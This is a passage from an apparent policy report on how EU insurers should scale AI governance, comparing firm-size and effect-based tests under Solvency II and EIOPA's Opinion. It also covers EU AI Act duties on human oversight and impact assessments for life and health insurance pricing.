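| Lawyer | Compliance and company secretary | Checks that each use is lawful and keeps the list of systems |
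| Head of claims | Owner of the claims model | Reads the error figures and can switch the model off |
| Outside audit firm | Internal audit | Tests the model and the controls around it |
| Outside contractor | Data protection officer | Checks how the model uses personal data |

The directive allows combined posts only if the insurer manages potential conflicts of interest properly and the combination does not compromise the person's ability to do the work.

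The actuary can safely set limits for the claims model because she didn't build it and doesn't use it. But if she also designs the motor tariff, she would be checking her own model as risk manager. The mutual could have an outside actuary or the finance director review the tariff once a year. The directive would also let the finance director run risk management while sitting on the board, but a finance director who had pressed for the claims model to save money would be a poor judge of whether it was safe.

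It would be a mistake for the head of claims to take on risk management, although the relief allows people with any other function to do so. She would be setting the error limit that her own department has to meet, and might be tempted to relax it when handlers were short of time.

Making the lawyer the data protection officer as well would save money. But Solvency II reliefs don't change the GDPR, and the Belgian fine of 2020 was for a similar combination of roles. Using an outside contractor, perhaps one shared with other mutuals, avoids the problem.

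The wording seems to let one person hold the actuarial, compliance and risk management functions together. At the mutual, nobody inside the firm could then dispute a low impact rating. Time would also be short, because an actuary who spends four days a week on reserves and prices has one day left for all the firm's other risks, including AI.

The audit firm has to stay separate because, even under the relief, the people who run the other three functions cannot take on internal audit. It should also be a firm that did not advise the mutual on choosing the claims model.

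The board would have less work, but its members would still decide which claims the software may settle on its own, approve the policy that records this, and act on each audit finding. If the insurer had only one important AI system, they might read a single page each quarter on the system's errors, complaints about it and any changes by the supplier. If the supplier refused to explain a change, the board would have to decide whether to keep using the product.

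### What no relief removes

Article 40 is not among the articles that the directive lists as containing reliefs, so the management body of the smallest insurer under Solvency II has the same ultimate responsibility as that of the largest. The directive also adds to Article 40 a requirement that members of the body "possess collectively sufficient knowledge, skills and experience" at all times. The word "collectively" should help small boards, because it supports the reading that members can meet EIOPA's demand for knowledge of AI as a group.

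The list also omits the articles on fitness, internal control and the quality of data used to calculate technical provisions. The Commission can grant further relief in more detailed rules, but those rules can't cancel a duty in the directive.

Small insurers still have duties under other laws. A small mutual's customers have the same rights over automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR as a large group's customers, though the AI Act makes separate concessions to smaller firms. An insurer also remains responsible for the AI systems it buys.

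### What Insurance Europe asked for

Insurance Europe wanted EIOPA to put more emphasis on small and medium-sized companies, in line with the Commission's efforts to simplify EU rules. In the summary of its response, Insurance Europe (2025) said the draft had to reflect proportionality more effectively. But it didn't propose a size threshold or a list of duties that small firms could drop. Its specific proposals were three distinctions that would help large insurers just as much.

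One distinction was between customer-facing and internal uses. A chatbot that answers policyholders would carry heavier duties than a tool that summarises meetings. DLA Piper reports that EIOPA accepted this distinction and added it to its examples of criteria for impact. Customers never see the mutual's claims model, but it affects them directly. EIOPA's example covers this case, since it contrasts customer-facing systems with internal ones that have no direct impact on customers.

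Insurance Europe also wanted different expectations for providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which only use them. This would matter most to small insurers, if they do buy a larger share of their systems. EIOPA did not reduce the deployer's responsibility, and a small insurer will find it harder to obtain the contract terms that EIOPA accepts in place of missing information. It may have to rely mainly on monitoring, which is harder with few claims.

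The last distinction was between generative AI, which produces text or images, and older machine learning. Insurance Europe argued that often nobody can explain in simple terms why a language model gave a particular answer, and that the usual accuracy percentages do not work when the same question can produce different answers, so it wanted more flexibility on explanations. The technical point is fair, but it is a reason to change the checks rather than reduce them. For example, a handler at the mutual can compare fifty AI-written summaries with the claim files and count how many leave out something important.

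The federation's most practical idea for a small firm was that EIOPA should accept a human on the loop as sufficient oversight and allow automated monitoring of low-risk systems, with people stepping in for important decisions or anomalies. A mutual with six claims handlers cannot have them reopen every small payment, but it can have the software alert the head of claims when refusals rise by a fifth in a week. That person still has to look into the alert, and the mutual should not use its small staff as a reason to treat the refusal of a large claim as low-risk.

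### Guidance for small insurers and brokers

EIOPA's guidance for small insurers has so far dealt with which firms qualify as small and non-complex. In April 2026 it published a technical specification of the criteria for insurers and groups, including how to calculate nine risk indicators, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *EIOPA publishes technical specification for small and non-complex undertakings and groups criteria* (2026). Its AI Opinion applies to firms of every size. DLA Piper reports that EIOPA promised to limit the burden on small businesses, but the concrete relief it describes is for low-risk systems, for which supervisors will expect little.

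The Central Bank of Ireland has likewise kept AI governance separate from the reliefs for small insurers. In its March 2026 newsletter, it tells insurers to scale their AI governance to the sensitivity and impact of each use, which is not the same as firm size. It separately mentions a survey of insurers, other than captives and a few special types, on whether they intend to apply for small and non-complex status. The results will help the Central Bank decide whether to set up a pre-application process for the reliefs.

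EIOPA plans more guidance on specific AI systems, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Lays Out AI Governance Expectations for Insurance Sector*. Guidance on claims models, for instance, would help a small insurer that owns one, particularly if it included a worked example for a firm without data scientists.

The Opinion also covers brokers, but only insurers and reinsurers can obtain small and non-complex status. A broker with three employees has no key functions to combine and no actuary to consult. If it uses a chatbot to compare policies, the owner is probably the only person who can oversee the chatbot. She could check a sample of its answers against the policy terms each week and stop using it for any product it repeatedly gets wrong.

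## The case for duties that follow the effect of the AI system

A customer whose insurer wrongly refuses an €8,000 claim loses €8,000, whatever the insurer's size. Supporters of an effect test conclude that an insurer's duties should depend much more on the harm its AI systems can do than on the insurer's size.

During EIOPA's 2025 consultation, the AAE asked whether an insurer's size or the effect of its AI system should decide how much governance the system needs. Its example was a small insurer with limited operations whose claims system could materially affect policyholders' lives. Existing texts support both answers. Solvency II scales duties to the nature, scale and complexity of an insurer's operations, while EIOPA's earlier work on digital ethics scales them to the risk of harm to individuals.

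In its October 2025 note, the AAE working group recommended a "dual lens" that considers both the firm's characteristics and the effect on customers. This works well when both lead to the same conclusion. The group didn't say which should prevail when they lead to different conclusions, although the association had asked about that case.

### Why the harm should decide

Customers do not agree to a lower standard of care when they choose a small insurer. Someone buying motor insurance compares prices and cover, but until she makes a claim she has no practical way of knowing that one insurer checks its claims software less thoroughly than another.

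A firm's size has also become a poor guide to what its software can do. An insurer with two people in IT, which could once run only simple programs, can now buy a claims model as complex as any a large group uses and use it to decide every claim automatically.

An effect test also helps large insurers. A large group may run two hundred AI systems, most of which sort post, transcribe calls or summarise meetings. If its duties depended only on its size, it would have to document all of them thoroughly, and its risk managers would have less time for the few that can harm customers.

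### EIOPA's two steps

EIOPA begins with the size-related wording of Article 41 of Solvency II, but the method it sets out in paragraphs 3.2 to 3.6 of the Opinion is mainly about the AI system's effects. The insurer first assesses the risk of each AI system within the Opinion's scope. This assessment can be short if the insurer expects little impact, as with a spam filter.

For customers, the insurer considers:

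- whether the system processes data on a large scale, and how sensitive the data are;
- how many customers it affects, including vulnerable ones;
- how far it can act autonomously;
- whether customers deal with it directly, or it serves internal purposes without directly affecting them;
- what harm it could do to an individual, for example through discrimination;
- whether underwriting requires certain personal data, such as age;
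- whether the line of business is compulsory or important for financial inclusion.

For the insurer itself, it considers:

- whether the system supports critical activities, so that a failure could interrupt the business;
- its possible effect on the firm's finances, such as claims, premiums and solvency ratios;
- its effect on the firm's legal obligations;
- the risk to the firm's reputation.

A few of these criteria are still tied to size, because a large insurer will usually affect more customers and process more data. But some of the others can weigh more heavily on a small firm. If an insurer's only claims model fails, the loss may threaten its solvency, while a group with forty models could absorb it.

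The insurer then chooses measures that suit the result. EIOPA applies this to every measure in the Opinion, including data governance, explainability and human oversight, and says that its expectations for systems with little impact "would be very limited". It returns to size in the annex, where it wants each firm to develop the framework that best fits the nature, scale and complexity of its business model. EIOPA seems to mean that a system's effect decides how much control it needs, and the firm's size influences how the firm organises that control.

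### How the 2021 report measures effect

EIOPA gives no scale for its criteria. EIOPA's Consultative Expert Group on Digital Ethics did so in 2021, and EIOPA reproduces the group's indicators in the annex as illustrations. The group separated the severity of a possible harm from the likelihood that it will occur, rated each as low, medium or high, and combined them in a grid:

| | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity |
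|---|---|---|---|
| High likelihood | Medium risk | High risk | High risk |
| Medium likelihood | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk |
| Low likelihood | Low risk | Low risk | Medium risk |

Ten indicators cover severity and seven cover likelihood. The firm decides how much weight to give each, and may treat a single indicator as enough to make a system high-risk. After putting its control measures in place, the firm reassesses the system to decide whether the measures together are sufficient. EIOPA's two steps do not include this reassessment, although a sample record in its annex covers largely the same points.

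"Likelihood" is a slightly misleading name. The indicators describe circumstances that make failure more likely, such as a complex model or data from an outside source, but don't estimate how often the system makes mistakes. They are useful before launch, when the firm has few results of its own. The AAE suggested removing or clarifying the two labels because firms might try to put numbers on matters they can judge better in words.

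### When one measure can make up for another

An insurer cannot always apply every measure fully. For example, nobody can completely explain how a neural network processes a photograph of a damaged car. EIOPA then lets the insurer compensate with better data governance, stricter limits on what the system may do, or more human oversight. A claims handler might compare the system's repair estimate with the photograph before the insurer makes an offer.

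The expert group also wanted insurers to compensate for limited human oversight of an automated process by using a more explainable model. People should at least be able to see how a model reaches its results if nobody reviews them individually.

EIOPA is stricter on opaque models than its expert group was. The group accepted such a model if its economic benefits "undoubtedly" outweighed the risks, even where alternatives existed, whereas EIOPA refers to uses for which there are "no suitable alternatives". An insurer that could use a readable set of rules to refuse claims would therefore struggle to justify an opaque model by adding a human reviewer. Some actuaries would go further. According to the AAE, its members wanted EIOPA to take a clearer position on models that nobody can fully explain, and possibly to restrict them where the impact is high.

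The expert group also warned that adding a human may not be enough if the insurer trained the system on biased data. Its example was a fraud system that leads loss adjusters to examine some ethnic groups more closely. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an insurer receives 1,000 claims from each of two districts, A and B, and fraud is equally common in both. Its investigators used to concentrate on district B, so the model has learned to flag more claims from there.

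| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent claims | 20 | 20 |
| Claims the model flags | 50 | 150 |
| Frauds among the flagged claims | 10 | 15 |
| Honest customers under investigation | 40 | 135 |

Suppose too that the investigators make no mistakes and clear every honest customer. Honest customers in district B are still more than three times as likely to be investigated as those in district A. A reviewer who opens one file at a time cannot see this, because the outcome in each file is correct. The insurer's new records will also show 15 frauds in district B and 10 in district A, and a model trained on them will keep flagging customers in district B more often.

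The group therefore wanted sound data management and statistical tests for discrimination in addition to human oversight. In this example, comparing the two districts would reveal the problem in an afternoon. One measure can compensate for another when it can detect the error that the other would have caught. A separate question is whether reviewers reliably correct even the errors they can see.

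### A small mutual and a large insurer

Suppose the same mutual, with 40 employees and 90,000 motor and home policies, now lets the model it bought refuse claims without a handler. The mutual receives 6,000 claims a year, and the model refuses 600. The supplier will not show how it trained the model.

The second firm is an insurer with 12,000 employees and five million customers. It uses a bought language model to search its manuals, policy wordings and committee papers. The tool has no access to customers' or employees' files.

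The table scores both systems using the group's definitions, with some judgement where these are loose.

| Indicator | Mutual: refusing claims | Large insurer: searching documents |
|---|---|---|
| **Severity for customers** | | |
| Number of customers | Medium | Low |
| Interaction with customers and their interests | High | Low |
| Vulnerable customers | High | Medium |
| Human autonomy | Low | Low |
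| Discrimination and fairness | High | Low |
| Importance of the line of business | High | Low |
| **Severity for the insurer** | | |
| Business continuity | Medium | Low |
| Financial impact | Medium | Low |
| Legal impact | Medium | Low |
| Reputation | Medium | Low |
| **Likelihood** | | |
| Evaluation or scoring of people | High | Low |
| Automated decisions | High | Low |
| Systematic monitoring of people | Low | Low |
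| Model complexity | High | High |
| New technology or process | Medium | Low |
| Type and amount of data | High | Low |
| Outside data and systems | High | High |

The mutual scores "medium" for business continuity because its handlers could decide claims by hand for a few weeks. It scores "high" for data because motor claims often include details of injuries. The group meant "human autonomy" to cover systems that influence how customers behave, and refusing a claim does not influence behaviour in that sense.

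The search tool has nothing to do with vulnerable customers, but it scores "medium" on that indicator because the group reserved "low" for systems that may help vulnerable people. The definition for discrimination has a similar problem, because one of its grounds for "high" is a complex algorithm that can reconstruct protected characteristics, which could cover almost any language model. The search tool scores "low" on discrimination because the indicator concerns personal information, and the tool handles none about customers.

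The mutual's system clearly scores high on likelihood. It probably scores high on severity too, since it can deprive people of money they are owed under compulsory motor cover. Even if the mutual rated the severity as medium, the system would still be high-risk under the grid. The large insurer's tool has low severity, so it would be low-risk, or medium-risk if its likelihood were high. A high likelihood would be hard to argue, since five of the seven likelihood indicators are "low".

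The two systems therefore need very different treatment:

| | Mutual | Large insurer |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Approves the system before launch and reads about it every quarter | Sees it as one line in the list of systems |
| Human review | A handler checks each refusal before the customer hears of it | The employee opens the source document before relying on an answer |
| Records | Full file on the system and a log of every refusal | Short entry giving its purpose, owner, supplier and rating |

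The mutual's board needs only a single page each quarter, as long as that page breaks down refusals and reversals by customer group. The insurance group's approval table supports this difference between the two boards because it reserves board approval for high-impact systems.

For claims, the group suggested that features such as a large amount, a vulnerable customer, suspected fraud, or a car that the customer cannot use could trigger human review. The mutual can go further and have its handlers check every refusal. If each of the 600 refusals takes 20 minutes, this comes to 200 hours a year, or about four hours a week shared among six handlers. The system would still pay simple claims automatically but would only recommend refusals.

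A strong reply to the argument that effect-based duties overwhelm small firms is that the work of reviewing decisions grows with the number of decisions, so a small insurer has less of it. This reply does not apply to fixed costs such as record-keeping.

For higher-risk uses, EIOPA lists eleven kinds of record that a firm could keep. They cover:

- the reasons for using AI;
- how the system fits into the firm's IT;
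- the staff involved;
- the collection, preparation and later processing of data (three separate records);
- the technical choices;
- the code and training data;
- the model's performance;
- its security;
- the assessment of its impact.

The mutual cannot supply the code or training data because it does not have them. The list allows alternative measures where keeping them would be too burdensome, as long as someone can still audit the model and hold the firm accountable.

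The mutual could test the model on its own past claims and keep the results. Its log could record the model version, the information the model used, the reason for each refusal and the handler's decision. EIOPA also expects insurers to give customers who ask a plain explanation of how AI influenced a decision that materially affects them, and the log would help the mutual do this.

The large insurer should review its rating of the search tool if people start using the tool for something else. For example, if claims handlers begin asking it whether a policy covers storm damage, a wrong answer could lead the insurer to wrongly refuse a claim. The insurer would need to rate this use separately, even though the software hasn't changed.

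### Where size and effect give opposite answers

If duties depended only on firm size, the heavier ones would shift from the mutual, whose software refuses claims, to the large insurer, whose software finds documents.

| Firm and use | Duties under a size test | Duties under an effect test |
|---|---|---|
| Small insurer, refusing claims | Light | Heavy |
| Small insurer, searching documents | Light | Light |
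| Large insurer, refusing claims | Heavy | Heavy |
| Large insurer, searching documents | Heavy | Light |

A defender of the size test can reply that total harm matters too. If 5% of the mutual's refusals are wrong, 30 customers a year lose money they are owed. An insurer a hundred times larger, with the same model and error rate, would wrongly refuse 3,000. A supervisor with few inspectors should probably visit the large insurer first.

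The argument from total harm is a good reason for supervisors to consider an insurer's size when planning inspections. It is a weaker reason to let the mutual leave its refusals unchecked, because each of its customers faces the same risk as a customer of the large firm. The argument mostly concerns proportionality for supervisors, which is a separate question from proportionality for insurers.

The mutual can also keep the reliefs for small insurers, such as combining posts, and still check one dangerous system thoroughly. If it cannot afford that check, it can let the model pay claims and leave every refusal to its handlers.

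### Are the criteria too vague?

One clear advantage of the size test is that anyone can apply it, because an insurer's annual premiums are either above €100 million or not. Insurance Europe complained that the proportionality criterion in the draft Opinion was "vague and undefined", and the final text still contains no thresholds or weights. The expert group's definitions are only a little better. The group rates a system "high" if it directly affects a "high number" of consumers but doesn't specify that number, and it left its definition of medium model complexity blank.

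Two careful insurers could therefore rate the same system differently. A less careful insurer could choose the rating that required less work, and its supervisor would have trouble proving that rating wrong.

Insurance Europe also objected to the criterion on discrimination. It argued that any system that affects customers, even indirectly, could discriminate, so the criterion would make all such systems high-risk. This reading of the Opinion goes too far, because EIOPA asks insurers to consider the criterion along with the others and does not attach a rating to it. Possible discrimination also varies in severity, and a model that refuses claims can do far more damage than one that decides which customers receive a newsletter. But the federation's worry has some basis in the expert group's report, which lets a firm treat one indicator as decisive.

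The vagueness of the effect test is a reason to make it more precise, which EIOPA could do without going back to basing duties on the insurer's size. For example, it could classify any system able to refuse a claim without a human decision as high-impact, and an internal search tool with no access to personal data as low-impact. Insurers would then need judgement only for the cases in between. Worked examples for common systems would also make the test more precise.

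### Five considerations from the United States

American regulators heard a similar approach at the NAIC's summer meeting in Columbus, Ohio, in August 2026. Mondaq (2026) reports that a presentation there identified five considerations for judging the risk of an AI use:

1. The importance of the decision that the system influences.
2. How much autonomy the system has.
3. Whether the insurer can reconstruct and explain what the system did.
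4. How quickly the system's behaviour can change, through drift or a supplier's updates.
5. How far the insurer depends on third parties, including whether it can test, challenge and override the system.

The considerations do not include the firm's size. According to Mondaq, the central question is whether the insurer's risk management is commensurate with the risk of the particular use. The considerations come from a presentation and are not a standard that the NAIC has adopted, but they improve on EIOPA's criteria in one respect. They include drift and suppliers in the rating itself, whereas EIOPA deals with these elsewhere in the Opinion. This matters because a system that was harmless at launch may become harmful after the supplier updates it.

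The two firms hardly differ on the last three considerations, since both use opaque models that a supplier can change at short notice. They differ on the first two, because the mutual's model makes important decisions alone and the search tool makes none. An insurer that added up five scores could therefore overrate the search tool's risk. It makes more sense to ask first what the system decides and how freely, and then to treat poor explanations, rapid change and dependence on a supplier as factors that make a serious risk worse.

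Under the fifth consideration, small insurers may even need more control over the same product than a large firm would, because they have a weaker position with suppliers.

### What would settle the dispute

EIOPA's impact assessment does little to resolve the matter because it gives no cost figures. EIOPA expected the Opinion to have limited costs for customers, insurers and supervisors, reasoning that its guidance was high-level and that insurers already had to obey the underlying laws. It did not distinguish between small and large firms.

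EIOPA considered and rejected two alternatives. It thought that doing nothing would leave insurers unsure what supervisors expected and let national approaches diverge. Insurers might also have had to rebuild their controls if guidance came later. The other alternative was detailed guidance for specific uses. EIOPA thought this could be expensive for firms and would take extensive resources to write, and that customers would remain exposed to some risks until it was ready. It acknowledged that the high-level guidance it chose may not be detailed enough for some uses. It did not assess an option with lighter duties for small insurers, so the document does not directly compare the two tests.

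Suppose the mutual's average refused claim is worth €3,000, so its 30 wrong refusals cost customers €90,000 a year. Suppose also that reviewing every refusal takes 200 hours, which costs €10,000 at €50 an hour. If handlers catch half the errors, the review saves customers €45,000 and is clearly worthwhile.

A full programme of testing, documentation and monitoring at €60,000 a year is harder to justify. It would have to prevent 20 of the 30 wrong refusals for customers to gain as much as the mutual spent. The insurer a hundred times larger would need to prevent only 20 of its 3,000. This is the best argument for considering size when choosing measures, but it does not support having none. The calculation also leaves out the further harm a refusal can do to someone who needs the money to replace a car.

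Real data of this kind would have to show how often AI systems wrongly refuse claims and what each control costs per claim, both broken down by firm size. The case for lighter duties would be much stronger if small insurers with lighter controls made no more mistakes than large ones. If they made more, that would provide the evidence the effect test currently lacks. Regulators could test the complaint about vagueness more cheaply by giving twenty insurers the same description of a system and comparing their ratings.

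The AAE asked EIOPA to monitor the practical impact on smaller insurers, particularly the work that documentation and data governance require. EIOPA could conveniently collect figures on this during its planned 2027 review of supervisory practices, but supervisors would have to ask firms for them well before then. According to Mondaq, twelve US states are trying out a questionnaire on insurers' AI risks and have used it in examinations. The states could also ask about error rates and costs.

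Even with such figures, one disagreement about values would remain. If protecting a small insurer's customers does cost more per person, someone has to decide whether those customers should pay higher premiums, accept more mistakes, or do without the automated system.

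## What the EU AI Act fixes for life and health insurance pricing

In life and health insurance, EU legislators have largely tied duties to the system's effect rather than the firm's size. Under the AI Act, a system that assesses or prices individuals for this cover is high-risk whoever uses it, and people must be able to oversee it. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), a regulation amending the Act, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027.

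Suppose a health insurer with 300 employees and €90 million in annual premiums sells private cover to individuals. Its data team has built a machine-learning model that uses application data to predict each applicant's medical costs and propose a premium. An underwriter can change the premium before the insurer sends the offer.

### Which systems are high-risk

Point 5(c) of Annex III covers AI systems "intended to be used for risk assessment and pricing" of natural persons (people, not companies) in life and health insurance. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission treats either use as enough, despite the word "and". Risk assessment means evaluating a person's risk profile to decide whether to offer, refuse or revoke cover, or what terms to set. Pricing means the methods and criteria that determine the premium.

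The draft guidelines place the boundary as follows:

| Product or system | High-risk? | Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Life, sickness and accident insurance | Yes | Accident and sickness policies usually pay for medical treatment |
| Long-term care insurance and personal pensions | Yes | They strongly affect a person's livelihood |
| Credit life insurance, which repays a loan if the borrower dies | Yes | It is life insurance whatever its purpose |
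| Insurance-based investment products | No | None given |
| Claims management | No | Checking a claim is distinct from assessing or pricing a risk |
| Life product design | No | Nobody evaluates an individual's risk |

The boundary between pricing and product design is less clear than the table suggests. The Commission lists a system that predicts a risk group's yearly medical cost as high-risk if the result becomes the premium for the group's members. An insurer can't avoid the high-risk duties by pricing groups instead of individuals. But it can use AI to design a life product and its "pricing framework" without taking on those duties. A sensible test is whether the system's output becomes a customer's premium.

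William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services* points out that point 5(c) has no exception for fraud detection, unlike the provision on credit scoring. If the health insurer adds a fraud check to its pricing model, the whole model stays high-risk. A genuinely separate fraud system falls outside point 5(c). The Commission similarly treats a model that calculates both premiums and the insurer's capital requirement as high-risk, but not a separate capital model.

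Parliament and the Council did not adopt the exclusion for generalised linear and additive models that EIOPA requested in April 2026. The Omnibus changes neither point 5(c) nor the definition of an AI system, so it is still disputed whether the Act covers regression models.

The Commission's guidelines may change, as they were still a draft when Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus* described them after the Omnibus appeared in July. Even the final version will not be binding, but Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* says that national authorities are expected to follow it.

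### The exceptions and the rule on profiling

Article 6(3) lets a provider treat a listed system as not high-risk if the system does at least one of the following:

- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by product.
- It improves the result of work a person has already finished, for example by finding contradictions in an underwriter's letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions or departures from them, and does not replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review.
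- It prepares for an assessment, for example by finding the internal rules that the underwriter will apply.

The provider makes this judgement itself, but must document it and register the system in an EU database. The Omnibus shortened the registration form but kept the duty to register. The European Commission wants providers to read the four conditions narrowly, because the exception removes protections for fundamental rights.

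None of the exceptions applies to a system that profiles people. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects of someone, such as their health or economic situation. The health insurer's model predicts an applicant's medical costs from her answers about her health, which is profiling. The model would remain high-risk even if an underwriter decided every case. In the Commission's view, human involvement cannot change a system's purpose, and human oversight is a duty for high-risk systems that does not exempt them from the classification.

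The insurer might try splitting the model in two, with one part turning doctors' letters into a list of diagnoses and the other calculating the premium. Converting text into structured data is one of the Act's examples of a narrow procedural task. But the Commission treats linked systems as one if their combined output materially influences a decision about an individual. This seems right, because a system that records "no history of diabetes" as "diabetes" can raise the premium as much as an error in the pricing formula.

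### What the provider must build in

The health insurer is both the provider and the deployer of its own model because the Act counts a firm's own use as "putting into service". If the insurer had bought the model, the supplier would normally be the provider. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the definitions.

Under Article 25, an insurer can also become the provider of a system it bought if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes its purpose to a high-risk one, for example by using a general-purpose chatbot to price health cover. The Omnibus requires the original supplier to help in such cases by providing documentation, information on known failures and access for testing. However, a supplier that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses does not have to help, and many suppliers may write this exclusion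 into their contracts.

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively "during the period in which they are in use", in the words of artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The provider can build the safeguards into the system where this is technically feasible, specify safeguards for the deployer to carry out, or do both. They must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. In proportion to the circumstances, they must give the people who oversee the system five abilities:

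| Ability | How the health insurer might provide it |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves oddly | The manual warns that the training data included few people over 75, and a screen shows unusual shifts in premiums |
| Stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine | In some cases the underwriter records her own estimate before she sees the model's |
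| Interpret the output correctly | The screen shows which answers raised the premium |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | The underwriter can change any premium without asking the developers |
| Interrupt the system and bring it safely to a halt | A switch sends new applications back to the old price table |

Suppose the model proposes a monthly premium of €96. The screen shows a base price of €60, plus €24 for a back operation, €9 for the applicant's occupation and €3 for region. The underwriter finds in the file that the operation was fifteen years ago and the applicant recovered fully, but the model has treated it as recent. The underwriter removes the €24 and offers €72. If the screen had shown only €96, the underwriter would have had little reason to look for the error. But with a complex model, such breakdowns are usually approximations, and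 the underwriter needs to know that.

Article 14 requires that people be able to override any output, but it doesn't require them to review every one. The insurer could let the model send routine offers automatically, as long as an underwriter could still correct any of them and stop the system.

The actuaries have asked for their sign-off under Solvency II to count as meaningful human oversight. Under the wording of Article 14, the sign-off could well be one of the safeguards, but it can't be the only one, because it doesn't give anyone the means to reverse a particular premium.

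Article 14 does not explain how to test whether oversight is effective. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation* (2025) expects methods to range from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. An authority could use a checklist to confirm that the health insurer's system has an override button, but it would need an experiment to find out whether underwriters use the button when they should.

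### Whom the insurer must assign

Under Article 26 (European Commission, *Article 26*), the insurer, as the deployer, must assign oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

At the health insurer, competence means being able to judge whether a diagnosis justifies a surcharge, so a medical underwriter is a more natural choice than a data scientist. She also needs training on this model. Authority means she can lower a premium or stop the system even if the sales director objects. Support includes enough time to review each file. An underwriter who must clear 60 files in an eight-hour day has eight minutes for each, which is rarely enough to read a long medical history.

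These people oversee one system, not the firm's use of AI as a whole. If the health insurer also bought a life underwriting system, it could assign different people to it, and neither group would need to know about the other's system. Article 26 gives them no firm-wide task, no right to report directly to the board and no protection from dismissal. It also leaves the insurer free to organise its own staff and resources. The Act therefore does not create an AI officer. An insurer that has one could assign her to oversee the pricing model, but only if she had the competence and time to do so.

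The duty falls on the insurer, so if an underwriter lacks the authority to correct a premium, regulators will pursue the insurer and not her.

Under Article 26, the insurer must also follow the provider's instructions and make sure any input data it controls are relevant and representative. It must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system in decisions about them, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If the insurer has reason to think the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend the system and inform the provider and the authority.

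The Omnibus added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must write guidelines, so more detail on these duties should follow.

### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Article 27 requires some deployers to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. The duty applies to public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and anyone who uses a high-risk system for credit scoring or for life and health insurance. Most private companies are exempt, but a private health insurer must carry out the assessment, even if it bought the system.

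The assessment has to describe:

- how the insurer will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people it is likely to affect;
- what harm it could do to them;
- how people will oversee it;
- what the insurer will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaints procedures.

The pricing model may set premiums that people with chronic illnesses cannot pay. It may also affect a less obvious group, people who have avoided doctors because they could not take time off work. Their files show few health problems, so the model may underprice them at first and raise their premiums sharply later.

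The insurer sends the results to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, and updates them when circumstances change. It doesn't need the authority's approval to start using the system, and Article 27 sets no level of risk at which the insurer must abandon the plan. The main benefit may be that, before the first applicant receives a price, the insurer has to write down who oversees the model.

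The Omnibus reduces the paperwork. The insurer may refer to its GDPR data protection impact assessment, or copy parts of it, where the two overlap. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, must also provide a template, including through an automated tool.

Another amendment may do more to improve the assessment. To find out whether a model treats an ethnic group unfairly, an insurer may need to know which customers belong to that group, but data protection law normally restricts the use of such data. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to use it to detect and correct bias. The amendment extends this permission to deployers, under strict conditions, so an insurer that bought its model can also run the test, though the amendment does not require it to.

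### How the Act fits with insurance governance rules

Insurers already have to monitor their operations and keep records under Solvency II. To avoid duplication, the Act treats some of its own duties as met when a financial institution complies with the internal governance rules of its sector.

| Duty | Who owes it | Effect of existing governance rules |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management system (Article 17) | Provider | Met, except for risk management, monitoring after launch and reporting of serious incidents |
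| Technical documentation | Provider | Kept with the firm's existing records |
| Monitoring the system in use (Article 26) | Deployer | Met |
| Logs | Provider and deployer | Kept with the firm's existing records |
| Design for human oversight (Article 14) | Provider | Not met |
| Assigning people to oversee the system (Article 26) | Deployer | Not met |
| Impact assessment (Article 27) | Deployer | Not met |
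| Conformity assessment and registration | Provider | Not met |

The conformity assessment is a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. For life and health pricing, the provider carries it out without an outside body. The health insurer may combine the Act's risk management with its existing procedures, but those procedures must then cover everything the Act requires.

The concession for deployers seems to apply only to monitoring, because it refers to "the monitoring obligation". The same paragraph of Article 26 also requires deployers to suspend a dangerous system and inform the authority. An insurer would be unwise to assume that good governance under Solvency II excuses it from informing the authority.

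The health insurer therefore meets its monitoring duty by following general governance rules that do not mention AI. It can and probably should use EIOPA's Opinion as a guide, but a supervisor could not formally rely on the Opinion for a high-risk model.

### Who supervises

Under Article 74, the authority that supervises an insurer's finances also enforces the Act for high-risk systems directly connected with its insurance business. A member state may choose another authority if it ensures coordination, so Insurance Europe's concern about two supervisors checking one insurer will be justified in only some countries. The data protection authority enforces the GDPR in either case.

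Buying a system can add another supervisor. The financial supervisor would oversee the insurer as deployer, but the supplier is usually a software firm that it doesn't supervise. If the supplier built the system on its own general-purpose AI model, the Omnibus gives the AI Office exclusive power over the supplier. If such a system overcharged diabetics, a national supervisor could examine how the insurer used it, and the AI Office could examine how the supplier built it. The AI Office's exclusive power doesn't cover systems that financial institutions provide themselves, so the health insurer's own model stays with national authorities.

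### What size changes

A small insurer's pricing model is high-risk under the same conditions as a large insurer's, and Articles 14, 26 and 27 contain no exemption for small firms. The Act's concessions to smaller firms mostly concern providers' paperwork and fines.

The AI Act uses general EU definitions of firm size, which differ from the criteria for small and non-complex insurers. A small or medium-sized enterprise (SME) has fewer than 250 employees, and either a turnover of at most €50 million or a balance sheet of at most €43 million. The Omnibus adds small mid-caps, which are larger than SMEs but have fewer than 750 employees, and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. The health insurer, with 300 employees and €90 million in premiums, is a small mid-cap, assuming no larger group owns it.

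| Concession | SME | Small mid-cap |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified form for technical documentation | Yes | Yes |
| Quality management in proportion to the provider's size | Yes | Yes |
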